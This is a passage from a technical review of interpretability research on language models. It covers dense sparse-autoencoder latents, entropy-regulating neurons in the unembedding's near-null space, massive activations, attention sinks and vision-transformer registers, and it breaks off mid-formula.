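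It is less clear how far the pattern extends beyond character counts. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* reports tests on bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers in Gemma 2 and Qwen3 models. One-dimensional curves divided among several features appeared only for quantities the model could compute locally from a token's identity. Quantities that required combining information across positions had higher-dimensional or incoherent representations. Claude's character count is an exception, since it adds up the lengths of many tokens.

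### Word class

Other dense latents respond to word class. Sun and colleagues recorded their activity on 10,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English tagged by part of speech, and measured how well the tags predicted whether a latent was active. Single classes, such as verbs, were poor predictors. A broader class of "meaningful words" (nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) predicted activity with an AUC of about 0.8 for many dense latents in early layers.

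The tag and the latent's activity are both yes-or-no values here, so the AUC is the average of two percentages: the share of tokens activating the latent that are meaningful words, and the share of other tokens that are not. An AUC of 0.8 could mean 80% for each, so the label is a fair summary with many exceptions. Sun and colleagues also chose this broad class after narrower ones had failed, which makes a good fit somewhat less impressive. In one layer 2 pair, one latent fired on content-heavy words and its partner on function words such as "the" and "in", but the partner also fired on proper nouns, which count as meaningful words.

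### The first letter of the next token

In the last layer, some dense latents affect which character the next token starts with. Sun and colleagues found them from the weights alone, by multiplying each latent's direction by the unembedding matrix to see how much the latent directly raises or lowers each token's score. They selected latents for which at least 90 of the 100 tokens raised most, or of the 100 lowered most, began with the same character.

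Layer 25 had 114 such "alphabet latents". Only 21 of them were dense, but these made up 20% of all the dense latents in that layer. One latent for the letter R was active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of its top 100 tokens began with that letter. Others were more specific and active much less often, such as one for tokens beginning with "br", which was active on 0.6% of tokens. Alphabet latents were dense only in the last layer.

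The test shows how a latent would change the scores, but not why it is active. A latent for the letter U fired on 11% of tokens, although far fewer English words begin with that letter. It must often be active when the next token begins with something else, perhaps because it makes small adjustments to many predictions. Testing this explanation would require removing the latent and measuring which predictions get worse.

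### Dense features in a transcoder

Similar features appear in a cross-layer transcoder, a different kind of dictionary. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes the ten densest of the transcoder's 30 million features. Brian Chen and Josh Batson examined these ten and had plausible interpretations for six. The six included features for content words, newlines and commas, one for places where a sentence is unlikely to end, and one for places where a sentence or clause might end. The content-word feature resembles the meaningful-word latents in Gemma.

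Chen and Batson were surprised to find such features, because they expected a dictionary of this size to split them into rarer ones. They suspected that all ten features have some interpretable role, since the dictionary had not split them. Their informal research note covered these ten features and did not test the effect of removing them.

Unlike dense SAE latents, these features did not form antipodal pairs. The features for content words, newlines and commas had cosine similarities of about 0.5. Even the two features for unlikely and possible sentence ends, which seem opposite in meaning, had a similarity of only −0.14. This difference makes sense because an SAE needs a pair to reproduce a signed quantity, whereas a transcoder approximates an MLP, whose response to a negative value need not be the reverse of its response to a positive one. Antipodal pairs therefore reflect how SAEs represent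 dense signals, and a model may have such signals even if its transcoder has no antipodal pairs.

### The first principal component

The pair of latents that follows the first principal component is easy to detect by its cosine similarity with that component. Sun and colleagues required a similarity above 0.75, which means that more than 56% of a latent's squared length lies along the component. The latents that met this threshold generally had no obvious meaning and fitted none of the other classes.

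Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, explain where the component comes from. In the middle layers of ten language models, it held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance, and they trace this dominance to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates on a few tokens. A dictionary has to reproduce this component to achieve a low error, but it can do so in many ways. Let v be the component's direction and u a direction perpendicular to it. A single latent can write 6v, or two latents can write it together:

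5 × (0.6v + 0.8u) + 5 × (0.6v − 0.8u) = 6v

Both versions are exact. TopK limits only the number of active latents, so it doesn't favor the single latent over the other two as long as the number active stays within k. A penalty on the sum of the activations would favor the single latent, because its activation is 6 while the other two add up to 10.

Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries from different random starting points and found both kinds of solution. Each model's dictionary had between 38 and 106 latents partly aligned with the component, and at most 2.6% of these recurred in another run. Latents closely aligned with the component recurred in every run, but half of the ten models had none. Gemma 2 2B had two, which fits the pair that Sun and colleagues found. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on the sum of the activations in GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important latents that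 recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or error. This supports the explanation, although most of those 50 were still only partly aligned with the component.

Massive activations occur on few tokens, but both latents in Gemma's pair are dense, so the component must also vary on ordinary tokens. Massive activations therefore probably do not account for everything the pair represents.

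### How much the classes cover

The 2025 taxonomy left more than half of the dense latents unexplained, even with further classes for latents that may track the current topic and for latents in the near-null space. In layer 25, alphabet latents made up 20% of the dense latents and near-null-space latents made up 40%, so the unexplained share must have been larger in other layers.

These figures depend on the cutoffs. A few latents passed two tests, and Sun and colleagues assigned them to the class whose test they trusted more. A latent that mixes two signals can also fail both tests. Suppose two unrelated signals each correlate at 0.5 with the property they track. A latent that combines them equally would correlate at only about 0.35 with each property, below the cutoff of 0.4. Some unexplained latents may therefore be mixtures of already named signals. Testing the whole dense subspace for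 each signal, instead of one latent at a time, would show how many.

Later work has mostly explained individual signals in more depth rather than tried to raise this coverage. Automatic labelling may not explain the rest either. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a reproduction of the line-breaking study, found cases where automatic descriptions failed for position features whose activity neither rises nor falls steadily. Similarly, when Gurnee and colleagues looked at the passages that activated their features, dozens of features seemed to be vaguely about newlines. They could tell these features apart only after measuring their activity on text with known line widths.

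## Signals that regulate output entropy

Many of the dense latents in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B belong to the near-null space, a set of residual-stream directions that the unembedding matrix maps close to zero. These latents barely change any token's score directly. Some of them still change the output entropy, because the model normalises the residual stream before it computes the scores.

### Lower confidence, same ranking

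Entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i. Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability and highest if all tokens are equally likely. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

For a vocabulary of three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, with an entropy of 0.83 nats. Halving every score keeps the tokens in the same order but changes the probabilities to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, which raises the entropy to 1.02 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10.

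A model can therefore become less confident by shrinking all its scores by the same factor. But layers can only add vectors to the residual stream, and adding is not shrinking. The shrinking happens in the normalisation step between the last layer and the unembedding matrix. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector x by the root mean square of its coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight γ:

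RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / √(mean of xᵢ²)

GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, rescales the vector to a fixed length, then multiplies by learned weights and adds a learned bias. If a component lengthens the vector in one direction, the rescaling therefore shrinks it in all the others.

### The near-null space

To change only the confidence, the added length has to lie in a direction that does not affect the scores. The singular value decomposition finds such directions by writing the unembedding matrix as a sum:

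W_U = σ₁ a₁ v₁ᵀ + σ₂ a₂ v₂ᵀ + …

The vᵢ are perpendicular unit directions in the residual stream, the aᵢ are perpendicular unit patterns of scores over the vocabulary, and the singular values σᵢ are ordered from largest to smallest. Moving one unit along vᵢ changes the scores by σᵢ aᵢ, so the scores hardly change if σᵢ is close to zero. The directions with the smallest singular values span the near-null space. Its size is partly a choice, and researchers have used anything from the last ten directions to the last 5%.

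Suppose the vector before normalisation has length L and leads to the scores 2, 1 and 0. A component now adds a vector of length √3 L in the near-null space, perpendicular to the original. By Pythagoras, the new length is

√(L² + 3L²) = 2L

Normalisation now divides by twice as much, which halves the scores and raises the entropy from 0.83 to 1.02 nats. An added vector of length L would shrink the scores only by a factor of √2, giving an entropy of 0.95 nats, so the method needs large vectors. It can also lower entropy. If the stream already has a large component in the near-null space, cancelling that component makes the model's predictions more confident.

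### Entropy neurons

Researchers noticed neurons that regulate output entropy before they understood how they work. Training usually penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps them is probably useful. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes neurons with large output weights but little direct effect on the scores, and calls them entropy neurons because raising their activation changed the output entropy unusually strongly. In some cases, raising the activation lowered the entropy, as would be expected if the neuron was cancelling a component already present, though the study did not test that explanation. The paper also reports two entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small with opposite effects, much like the antipodal pairs in sparse dictionaries.

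Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, tested the mechanism. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average over many texts and measured how much the model's loss changed on each token. Then they did the same with the denominator of the final LayerNorm frozen at its original value, which leaves only the neuron's direct effect on the scores. The share of the effect that passes through normalisation is

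1 − (direct effect / total effect)

Freezing made no significant difference for 100 random last-layer neurons in GPT-2 Small, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of the effect, and in some cases most of it. These six neurons wrote almost entirely to the near-null space, which is easy to see in this model because its singular values drop to nearly zero after about the 755th of 768. This leaves about a dozen dimensions that the model could have used to tell tokens apart but doesn't.

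Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in seven models with up to 7 billion parameters. Normalisation accounted for about 80% of the neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, may be one reason for the difference. Of two otherwise identical Pythia models, the one trained with dropout had a more pronounced near-null space, but the researchers did not test whether it also had stronger entropy neurons.

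### What the neurons do on real text

The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small works as a hedge against confident errors. When Stolfo and colleagues kept its activation from rising above its average, the loss fell slightly on tokens that the model predicted correctly and rose sharply on some that it got confidently wrong.

One neuron that raises output entropy is especially active in repeated text, where models assign very high probability to the repetition continuing. On sequences of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy, limiting the neuron's activation reduced entropy during the copy by up to 70%. On natural text with repeated six-token phrases, the reduction was up to 20%. The neuron is driven by induction heads, which are attention heads that find the earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Switching off the most important of these heads cut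 the neuron's average activation from about 9 to about 4. Replacing that head's output with its average over repeated text cut the activation only to about 8. Since the average contains no information about particular tokens, the neuron mainly responds to repetition itself.

Models can also change their confidence without using the near-null space. The same study found "token frequency neurons", which shift the predicted distribution towards or away from the tokens' overall frequencies. These neurons change the tokens' scores directly, some more than others.

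Entropy neurons may sometimes change the ranking of tokens too. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examined cases where a prompt contradicts what a model learned in training. Ablating entropy neurons changed the source of the model's answer more often than ablating random neurons did. Rescaling the scores cannot change which token is most likely, so if the answers were the model's most likely tokens, the neurons must also have affected the scores directly.

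### Models without normalisation

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed the mechanism entirely rather than freezing the scale for one measurement. They replaced the denominator of every LayerNorm in GPT-2 with a constant, one at a time, and trained the model briefly after each replacement so that it could adjust. In the resulting version of GPT-2 Medium, ablating the three strongest entropy neurons no longer changed the loss.

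The model without normalisation was also more confident than the original. Its average entropy was 2.53 nats instead of 2.86, and its predicted probabilities matched its accuracy less well. The loss of the entropy neurons may explain part of this, but Baroni and colleagues think the change is too large for that to be the only cause. The model's loss on web text was only 0.025 higher than that of a model given the same extra training with its normalisation intact. Entropy neurons therefore improve predictions a little, but a model can do without them.

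Interpretability researchers often treat the normalisation scale as a constant to keep their calculations linear, which makes an entropy neuron seem to do almost nothing. In the original GPT-2 Small, estimates of the attention heads' direct effects that used this simplification were off by about half the size of the true effects on average.

### Attention sinks in the same space

The near-null space also carries signals that have little to do with entropy. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) studied the last 5% of singular directions in LLaMA2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. He called these directions "dark", by analogy with dark matter, and expected them to hold global information about the text. He removed various bands of directions from the residual stream after a given layer and measured the loss. After some early layers, the loss stayed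 high unless he kept the last 5%, even when he kept nearly all the other directions.

The reason was attention sinks, tokens that receive much attention although their content is not needed. In the 13B model, the MLP in layer 3 writes a very large vector to the first token, almost entirely in the dark directions, and attention heads that aren't needed for the current input attend to that token. To check that the dark directions mainly serve this purpose, Cancedda swapped the filtered components between different texts instead of deleting them. The first token is the same in every text, so the swap changed every token except the sink. The last 5% of directions then no longer made a special difference, although they did when he filtered only the first token.

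Removing a quarter of all directions after layer 12 raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74, as long as the darkest 5% were kept.

Both uses work because a model can store a large vector in these directions for dozens of layers without disturbing its predictions much. The sink signal matters in the middle of the model, and the last few layers of LLaMA2 13B erase it, whereas entropy neurons act just before the model computes its output scores.

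### How null the space is

A small singular value does not guarantee a small effect on the prediction. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) tested this in ten Pythia, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models. Xu took the part of the final vector in the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values, replaced it with its average, and compared the result with random changes of the same length. Xu froze the normalisation scale to measure only direct effects. The replacement moved the scores less than the random changes did, but it changed the predicted probabilities and the loss several times as much.

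This is possible because a singular value weights every token in the vocabulary equally, while the prediction depends mostly on a few likely ones. Suppose "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of 0.5. Raising the score of "cup" by 0.5 and lowering the score of "glass" by 0.5 changes their probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27. The same change to two very unlikely tokens has almost no effect on the prediction. In Xu's models, an unusually large share of the difference between the two leading tokens lay in the last 5% of directions.

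The finding does not contradict the work on entropy neurons, which concerns directions that are almost exactly null. Most of the last 5% are not that close to null, and their average squared singular value was still 31–41% of the average over all directions. In Qwen3-8B, the last 5% contained only two almost exactly null directions, but these accounted for 43% of the squared length of the change. When Xu left them out, the direct effect of the remaining directions was even stronger. A few almost exactly null directions can therefore hold much of the vector's length, which suits them to regulating the scale, while the other directions in the last 5% help decide between likely tokens.

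In the Qwen models, the null directions arise where RMSNorm's learned weight γ is close to zero. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) describes the same mechanism for large values in fixed coordinates of the residual stream: they enlarge RMSNorm's denominator, and then a small γ removes them. Giving the model an explicit gate for rescaling reduced its reliance on these values without worsening its performance.

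### Dense latents in the near-null space

Since this space can hold much of the residual stream's length, a dictionary has to represent it to reconstruct activations well. Sun and colleagues therefore looked in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B for latents that read from the last ten singular directions. They counted a latent if more than 0.2 of the length of its encoder direction lay in this near-null space. Fewer than 1 in 200 latents qualified, but 75% of those were dense. These roughly 40 dense latents made up 40% of all the dense latents in the layer. The threshold is loose, because 0.2 of the length is only 4% of the squared length, so many of these latents may mostly represent something else.

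Their activations on text were hard to interpret, and they mostly promoted tokens that rarely appeared in training. This makes sense if their purpose is not to promote tokens.

The researchers tested the effect on entropy of latents with more than 0.3 of their length in the space, taking one from each antipodal pair. They fixed the residual stream's component along each latent's direction at a constant value and compared the change in entropy with the change for 50 random latents. Some of the chosen latents changed the entropy far more than the random ones, and latent 14325 had the largest effect. Ablating the direction it shares with its partner, latent 13748, lowered the entropy, and the combined activation of the two closely followed the entropy from token to token. Freezing the RMSNorm scale made the effect much smaller. The pair therefore seems to represent the kind of signal that entropy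 neurons write. It also makes sense that the pair is dense, since every prediction has some level of confidence.

Other latents in the group had a negligible effect on entropy. Sun and colleagues do not identify them individually, but suggest that they might track attention sinks. In the last layer, such a signal could only be left over from earlier layers, because no attention heads remain to use it. Xu's results suggest that some of these latents may instead help choose between the leading tokens. A test based on entropy could miss this, because entropy stays the same if two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 swap places. Measuring the change in the whole predicted distribution would show whether these latents affect the model's predictions.

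### Confidence after post-training

Most of this evidence comes from models trained only to predict text. Further training often makes models more confident without making them more accurate. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), instruction tuning reduced the entropy of a Qwen model's answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, from 0.430 to 0.131. A Llama model's accuracy on easy science questions stayed at 82.2%, while its stated confidence rose from 49.2% to 90.4%. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems can have a similar effect. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that this training raised the probabilities Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave to its own responses and narrowed the gap in probability between correct and incorrect ones.

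Changes to the entropy neurons themselves probably do not explain the drop in output entropy after post-training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) identified ten entropy neurons in each model and found that base and post-trained versions largely shared them, with very similar output weights. But these neurons could still be less active after post-training. One could test this by setting their activations in the post-trained model to their base-model values on the same text and measuring how much of the lost entropy returns.

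Post-trained models also have internal representations of their own entropy that do little to control it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that these representations lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces when a model read its own text and when it read another model's. Pushing activations towards the pattern for a given entropy level changed the model's entropy only slightly. Correlation with entropy is therefore not enough to show that a direction regulates it, which is why the ablation of Gemma's pair matters.

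Confidence in a whole answer may have a sparser basis. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) used a small set of neurons in each of four models, including Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3.5-0.8B, to predict, before the model began its response, whether it would answer correctly. On average, these neurons predicted correctness better than a linear probe on the full hidden state. Confidence in an answer differs from next-token entropy because a model can be sure of every next token in a solution that turns out to be wrong.

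## Massive activations, attention sinks and register tokens

In many language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream take enormous values on a few tokens, nearly always including the first. These massive activations hardly change from one text to the next, so they carry almost no information about the text. Attention heads still depend on them. A head's attention weights must sum to one even when the head has nothing useful to add, and massive activations make it easy to direct that attention to a particular token, called an attention sink. Massive activations also distort sparse dictionaries, because they account for most of the variance that a dictionary has to reproduce.

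### Weights that sum to one

For each token, an attention head computes a query, and for each token it can attend to, a key and a value. The weight on token j is

wⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

where q is the query, kⱼ is the key of token j and d is the number of coordinates in a key. The head outputs the weighted sum of the values, Σ wⱼ vⱼ. Softmax makes all the weights positive and makes them sum to 1, so a head cannot ignore every token. But many heads do something that is only occasionally useful. The rest of the time, such a head can have almost no effect if it puts nearly all its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero.

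*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes a simple example, an attention head in the first layer of Gemma 7B. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise, it attends mostly to the beginning-of-sequence token, a special marker that precedes the text. In this example, the marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest.

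Xiao, Tian and colleagues introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). They wanted to run language models on endless streams of text. Models store the keys and values of earlier tokens, and keeping only the most recent ones saves memory. But when Llama-2-13B kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, its perplexity on a book was 5,158. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between five equally likely tokens. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 brought perplexity down to 5.40. When the researchers replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, perplexity was only 5.60, so their position mattered much more than their content.

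Discarding a sink does so much damage because the sink supplies most of the softmax denominator. Suppose a sink with a value vector near zero gets 90% of a head's attention. Without the sink, the other tokens' weights become ten times as large, and so does the head's output. A head that barely affected the residual stream now adds a large vector that has little to do with the current token.

### How a model builds a sink

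Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, counted an activation as massive if its magnitude was above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median in its layer. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest magnitude was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 activations in a layer's output for a short text were massive, and they were always in the same two coordinates, on the first token and on the first full stop or newline. In LLaMA2-13B, massive activations occurred only on the first token, while in Mixtral-8x7B they also occurred on some words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of".

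Massive activations appear suddenly. In LLaMA2-7B they are absent before layer 2 and then stay nearly constant until layer 30. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them to one or two early MLPs, which multiply two projections of their input. On the affected tokens, the value that such an MLP writes to coordinate k is approximately

λₖ (s · h)²

where h is the MLP's normalised input, s is a fixed direction, and λₖ is very large for only a few coordinates. Because of the square, a token with ten times as large a component along s gets a value 100 times as large. The affected coordinates all have nearly the same s, which explains why they become huge together and in fixed proportions. The layers in between barely change these values, and one or a few late layers cancel them by writing values of the opposite sign.

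The first token lines up with s because it can attend only to itself. Its attention weight on itself is 1 in every head, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. In seven Llama and Qwen models, over 98% of vocabulary items produced massive activations when they came first, but rarely did in later positions. Full stops and newlines attend mostly to themselves in early layers, which has a similar effect.

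Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single coordinate of the MLP's input, at a fixed position in each model, controls whether massive activations appear. This would agree with the previous finding if s lies mostly along that coordinate.

Each attention layer normalises its input, which shrinks massive activations along with the other coordinates. For example, a vector of 4,096 coordinates with 2,600 in one, −1,500 in another and about 0.2 in the rest has a root mean square of about 47. Dividing by this leaves 55 and −32 in the two large coordinates and about 0.004 in the others. The token's original content has almost disappeared, and any other token with massive activations in the same proportions becomes nearly the same vector. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured cosine similarities close to 1 between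 such tokens.

A head's key matrix turns this near-constant vector into a near-constant key. During training, the head can therefore learn queries that match this key by default, and its value matrix can learn to map the same vector to nearly zero. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found this pattern in LLaMA3-8B, where the first token's residual vector was much longer than those of other tokens, but its keys and values were much shorter. The key still attracted attention because its direction was close to that of the queries.

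### Constants that the model depends on

Sun, Chen and colleagues changed the massive activations in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run normally. When they set the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, perplexity became infinite, and average accuracy on five multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests fell from 69% to 37%. Setting the same number of typical values to zero had no effect. Setting the massive activations to their averages over 100 texts left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 69%, so the model's performance doesn't depend on how these values vary between texts.

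Massive activations therefore work like a bias, a constant that a network adds regardless of its input. Sun, Chen and colleagues also split the attention output in LLaMA2-7B into the part from sinks and the part from other tokens. The part from sinks was nearly identical at every token and similar across texts. So a head that attends to a sink can add a small constant instead of exactly zero.

Massive activations are easy to describe despite their size because their values are constant, unlike those of position or output entropy, which change from token to token and affect what the model predicts.

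### When sinks appear in training

Gu and colleagues trained language models with about 60 million parameters on 5 billion tokens, and counted a head as having an attention sink if its average attention to the first token was above 0.3. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000 and then became more common, with 18% of heads having one by the end of training. With a low learning rate, sinks appeared later and were weaker, and with too little training data they disappeared. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, made sinks more common up to a point. Without it, 15% of heads had a sink, compared with 41% at a high setting, where the model's loss was slightly worse.

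The position of the sink depends on the training data. Replacing the first two tokens of every training sample with random ones mostly moved the sink to the second token. Always putting the same token in second or third place moved the sink to that position.

Attention sinks depend on the model telling one token apart from the rest. When a text repeats a single token, every token has the same residual vector as the first in models such as Mistral 7B, which represent position only inside attention. All the tokens therefore have massive activations, and attention spreads evenly over them. The share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 97% on ordinary text to zero on repeated tokens.

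### How much information to mix

Attention mixes information between tokens, and repeating this over many layers can make the tokens' vectors too similar. Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks prevent this. They derive an upper bound on how much a small change to one token can affect another token's final vector. The bound adds up all the paths from the first token to the second through the layers, and each path contributes the product of the attention weights along it. If sinks receive 90% of the attention in two layers, a path that moves between ordinary tokens in both layers contributes at most 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

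To test the idea, Barbero and colleagues changed a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how much the other tokens' vectors changed in Gemma 7B. The change spread much further when they removed the beginning-of-sequence token. Larger models, which have more layers that mix information between tokens, also had more sinks. In Llama 3.1, the share of heads with an average weight above 0.8 on the first token was 46% in the 8B model, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. In small models that they trained themselves, sinks were almost absent with a context of 128 tokens and became common with longer contexts.

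The Gemma experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing the beginning-of-sequence token may damage the model in other ways. In Barbero and colleagues' small models, removing this token when it had always come first in training raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma depends on the token as heavily, its vectors would change erratically whether or not sinks normally limit mixing.

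Another result from Sun, Canziani and colleagues is hard to reconcile with this explanation. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and, in one version, computed the training loss only at positions from 1,024 to 4,096. The share of heads with sinks fell from 46% to 13%, while perplexity stayed at 10.1. If long texts made sinks necessary, this model should have needed them most. The researchers conclude that sinks mainly help heads predict from nearby words, by letting them ignore distant text when it isn't useful. In both explanations, a sink limits what a head brings in from elsewhere, but only the first implies that more context requires more sinks.

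### Register tokens in vision models

Vision transformers split an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that 2.37% of the patch tokens in the largest DINOv2 model had unusually long vectors. These outliers were mostly in uniform background areas, where a patch closely resembles its neighbours and adds little information. They first stood out around layer 15 of 40 and appeared only after a third of training. Only the three largest of the six model sizes tested had them.

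Darcet and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on single patch tokens. The classifiers recovered a patch's position 23% of the time from an outlier token, compared with 42% from a normal one. Outliers were much better for classifying the whole image. On a set of aircraft photographs, accuracy was 79% with an outlier and 17% with a normal token. The researchers concluded that the model discards the local content of redundant patches and uses their tokens to store global information.

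If so, giving the model tokens reserved for this purpose should stop it from using the patches. Darcet and colleagues added a few learnable tokens, called registers, to the input and discarded their outputs. The outliers disappeared from the patches. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, rose from 84.3% to 84.8%. Its largest gain was in locating objects from the patch vectors without labels, where its score rose from 35 to 55. The same score fell slightly for OpenCLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Registers are now standard in some designs, and *ViT-5* (2026) uses four in all its models.

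Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, achieved much the same without retraining. In OpenCLIP, fewer than ten neurons in the layer 6 MLP seemed to create the outliers. The researchers moved the outliers to a chosen token by copying these neurons' highest activations there and setting the neurons to zero on every patch. Moving the outliers to an extra token, initially all zeros, cleared them from the image. On DINOv2, this matched trained registers at labelling image regions. Deleting the outliers lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%, so the model needed them, though not in the image itself.

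Probes show that registers contain global information about the image, but it is less clear that the model uses it. Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced every register vector in every layer with its average over 10,000 images, which removed everything specific to the image. The largest model's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 87.0%, and the accuracy of the three smaller models changed by at most 0.2 points, so classification doesn't require the image-specific information. As in language models, the registers' main contribution may be a constant. The experiment doesn't show whether other tasks, such as locating objects, use the image-specific information.

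### Sinks without massive activations

Massive activations are one way to create a sink, but a model can learn others. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained several variants of their 7-billion-parameter model from scratch. In the table, a head has a sink if it puts a large share of its attention on the first token. The last column gives the largest activation.

| Variant | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
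|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each layer's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Extra output normalisation, with queries and keys normalised | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Bounded function instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Input-dependent gate on each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Fixed gate on each head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |

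Normalising each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream prevents any layer from adding huge values, but nearly as many heads still had sinks. The variant with a bounded function limits each coordinate separately, so a few large coordinates cannot shrink all the others. It had the most sinks in the table, although its largest activation was only 153. Conversely, training only on late positions removed most of the sinks but made the largest activation ten times as large.

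These comparisons show that sinks and massive activations are not a single phenomenon, but in trained models that have both, sinks still depend on massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues' zeroing experiment is consistent with the new results because a model that has learned to identify sinks by their huge coordinates cannot switch to another method when those coordinates are zeroed.

### Gates and learned sinks

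If a sink gives a head a way to do nothing, an explicit off switch should make it unnecessary. Gated attention multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token's residual vector x:

output = g(x) × Σ wⱼ vⱼ

When g(x) is near zero, the head has no effect, regardless of where it attends. As the table shows, this input-dependent gate removed most sinks and nearly all of the massive activations without increasing perplexity. A gate with a fixed value left most sinks in place. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens with input-dependent gates had no attention sinks. It attributes their better performance partly to the gates' sparsity, since their values are often close to zero.

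Another solution keeps softmax but adds a learned number b, sometimes called a sink logit, to each head:

wⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / (exp(b) + Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / √d))

The weights on real tokens can now sum to less than 1. This is equivalent to adding an imaginary token with a constant score b and a value of zero. The term has to be flexible enough to replace a sink. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model with b fixed at zero, and it still relied on the first few tokens. Gu and colleagues instead gave each head an extra learned key with a value of zero. The sinks moved from the first token to this key, the massive activations disappeared, and the loss barely changed. When they fixed the extra value at a large vector instead of zero, many sinks moved back to the first token. An extra learned value without a key made almost no difference. The heads need a key that can absorb attention without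 contributing much to the output.

Transformers can also work without softmax. Gu and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters in which a sigmoid function sets each attention weight separately, so the weights need not sum to 1. Only 2% of heads had a sink, compared with 45% in the softmax version, and there were no massive activations. The loss was slightly worse, at 3.10 instead of 3.07. When they forced the weights in a small sigmoid model to sum to 1, sinks developed again. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) makes the related theoretical claim that softmax transformers cannot avoid sinks on tasks that depend on a trigger, which is the kind of task the apostrophe head performs.

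So language models need neither attention sinks nor massive activations. Removing them has few drawbacks and some practical benefits. For example, *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) notes that massive activations in Gemma 3 can exceed the largest number that a common 16-bit format can hold, which makes the computation fail. A gated model still has to set how much each head contributes at every token, as sinks and massive activations once did, but it does this with an explicit number that researchers can read directly, instead of as a side effect of where the head attends.

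Some large values also remain because they rescale the vector during normalisation, which an off switch for attention heads does not do. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, has such a switch in the form of learned sinks. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* found neither attention sinks on real tokens nor massive activations in GPT-OSS, but it did find "residual sinks", the large values in fixed coordinates that do this rescaling. In Qwen3-Next, which has gated attention, attention sinks were weaker than in the other models.

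### Effects on sparse dictionaries

Reconstruction error depends on squared distances, so a few very long vectors can outweigh all the others. Suppose most residual vectors have a squared length of 1,000, and one in 1,000 has a squared length of 9 million. Those rare vectors account for 90% of the total squared length. Since massive activations always occur in the same coordinates and proportions, most of the variance lies along the first principal component.

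A dictionary can therefore score very well by reproducing this component and little else. Let w be the component's share of the variance. The fraction of variance unexplained is then

FVU = w × FVU(component) + (1 − w) × FVU(rest)

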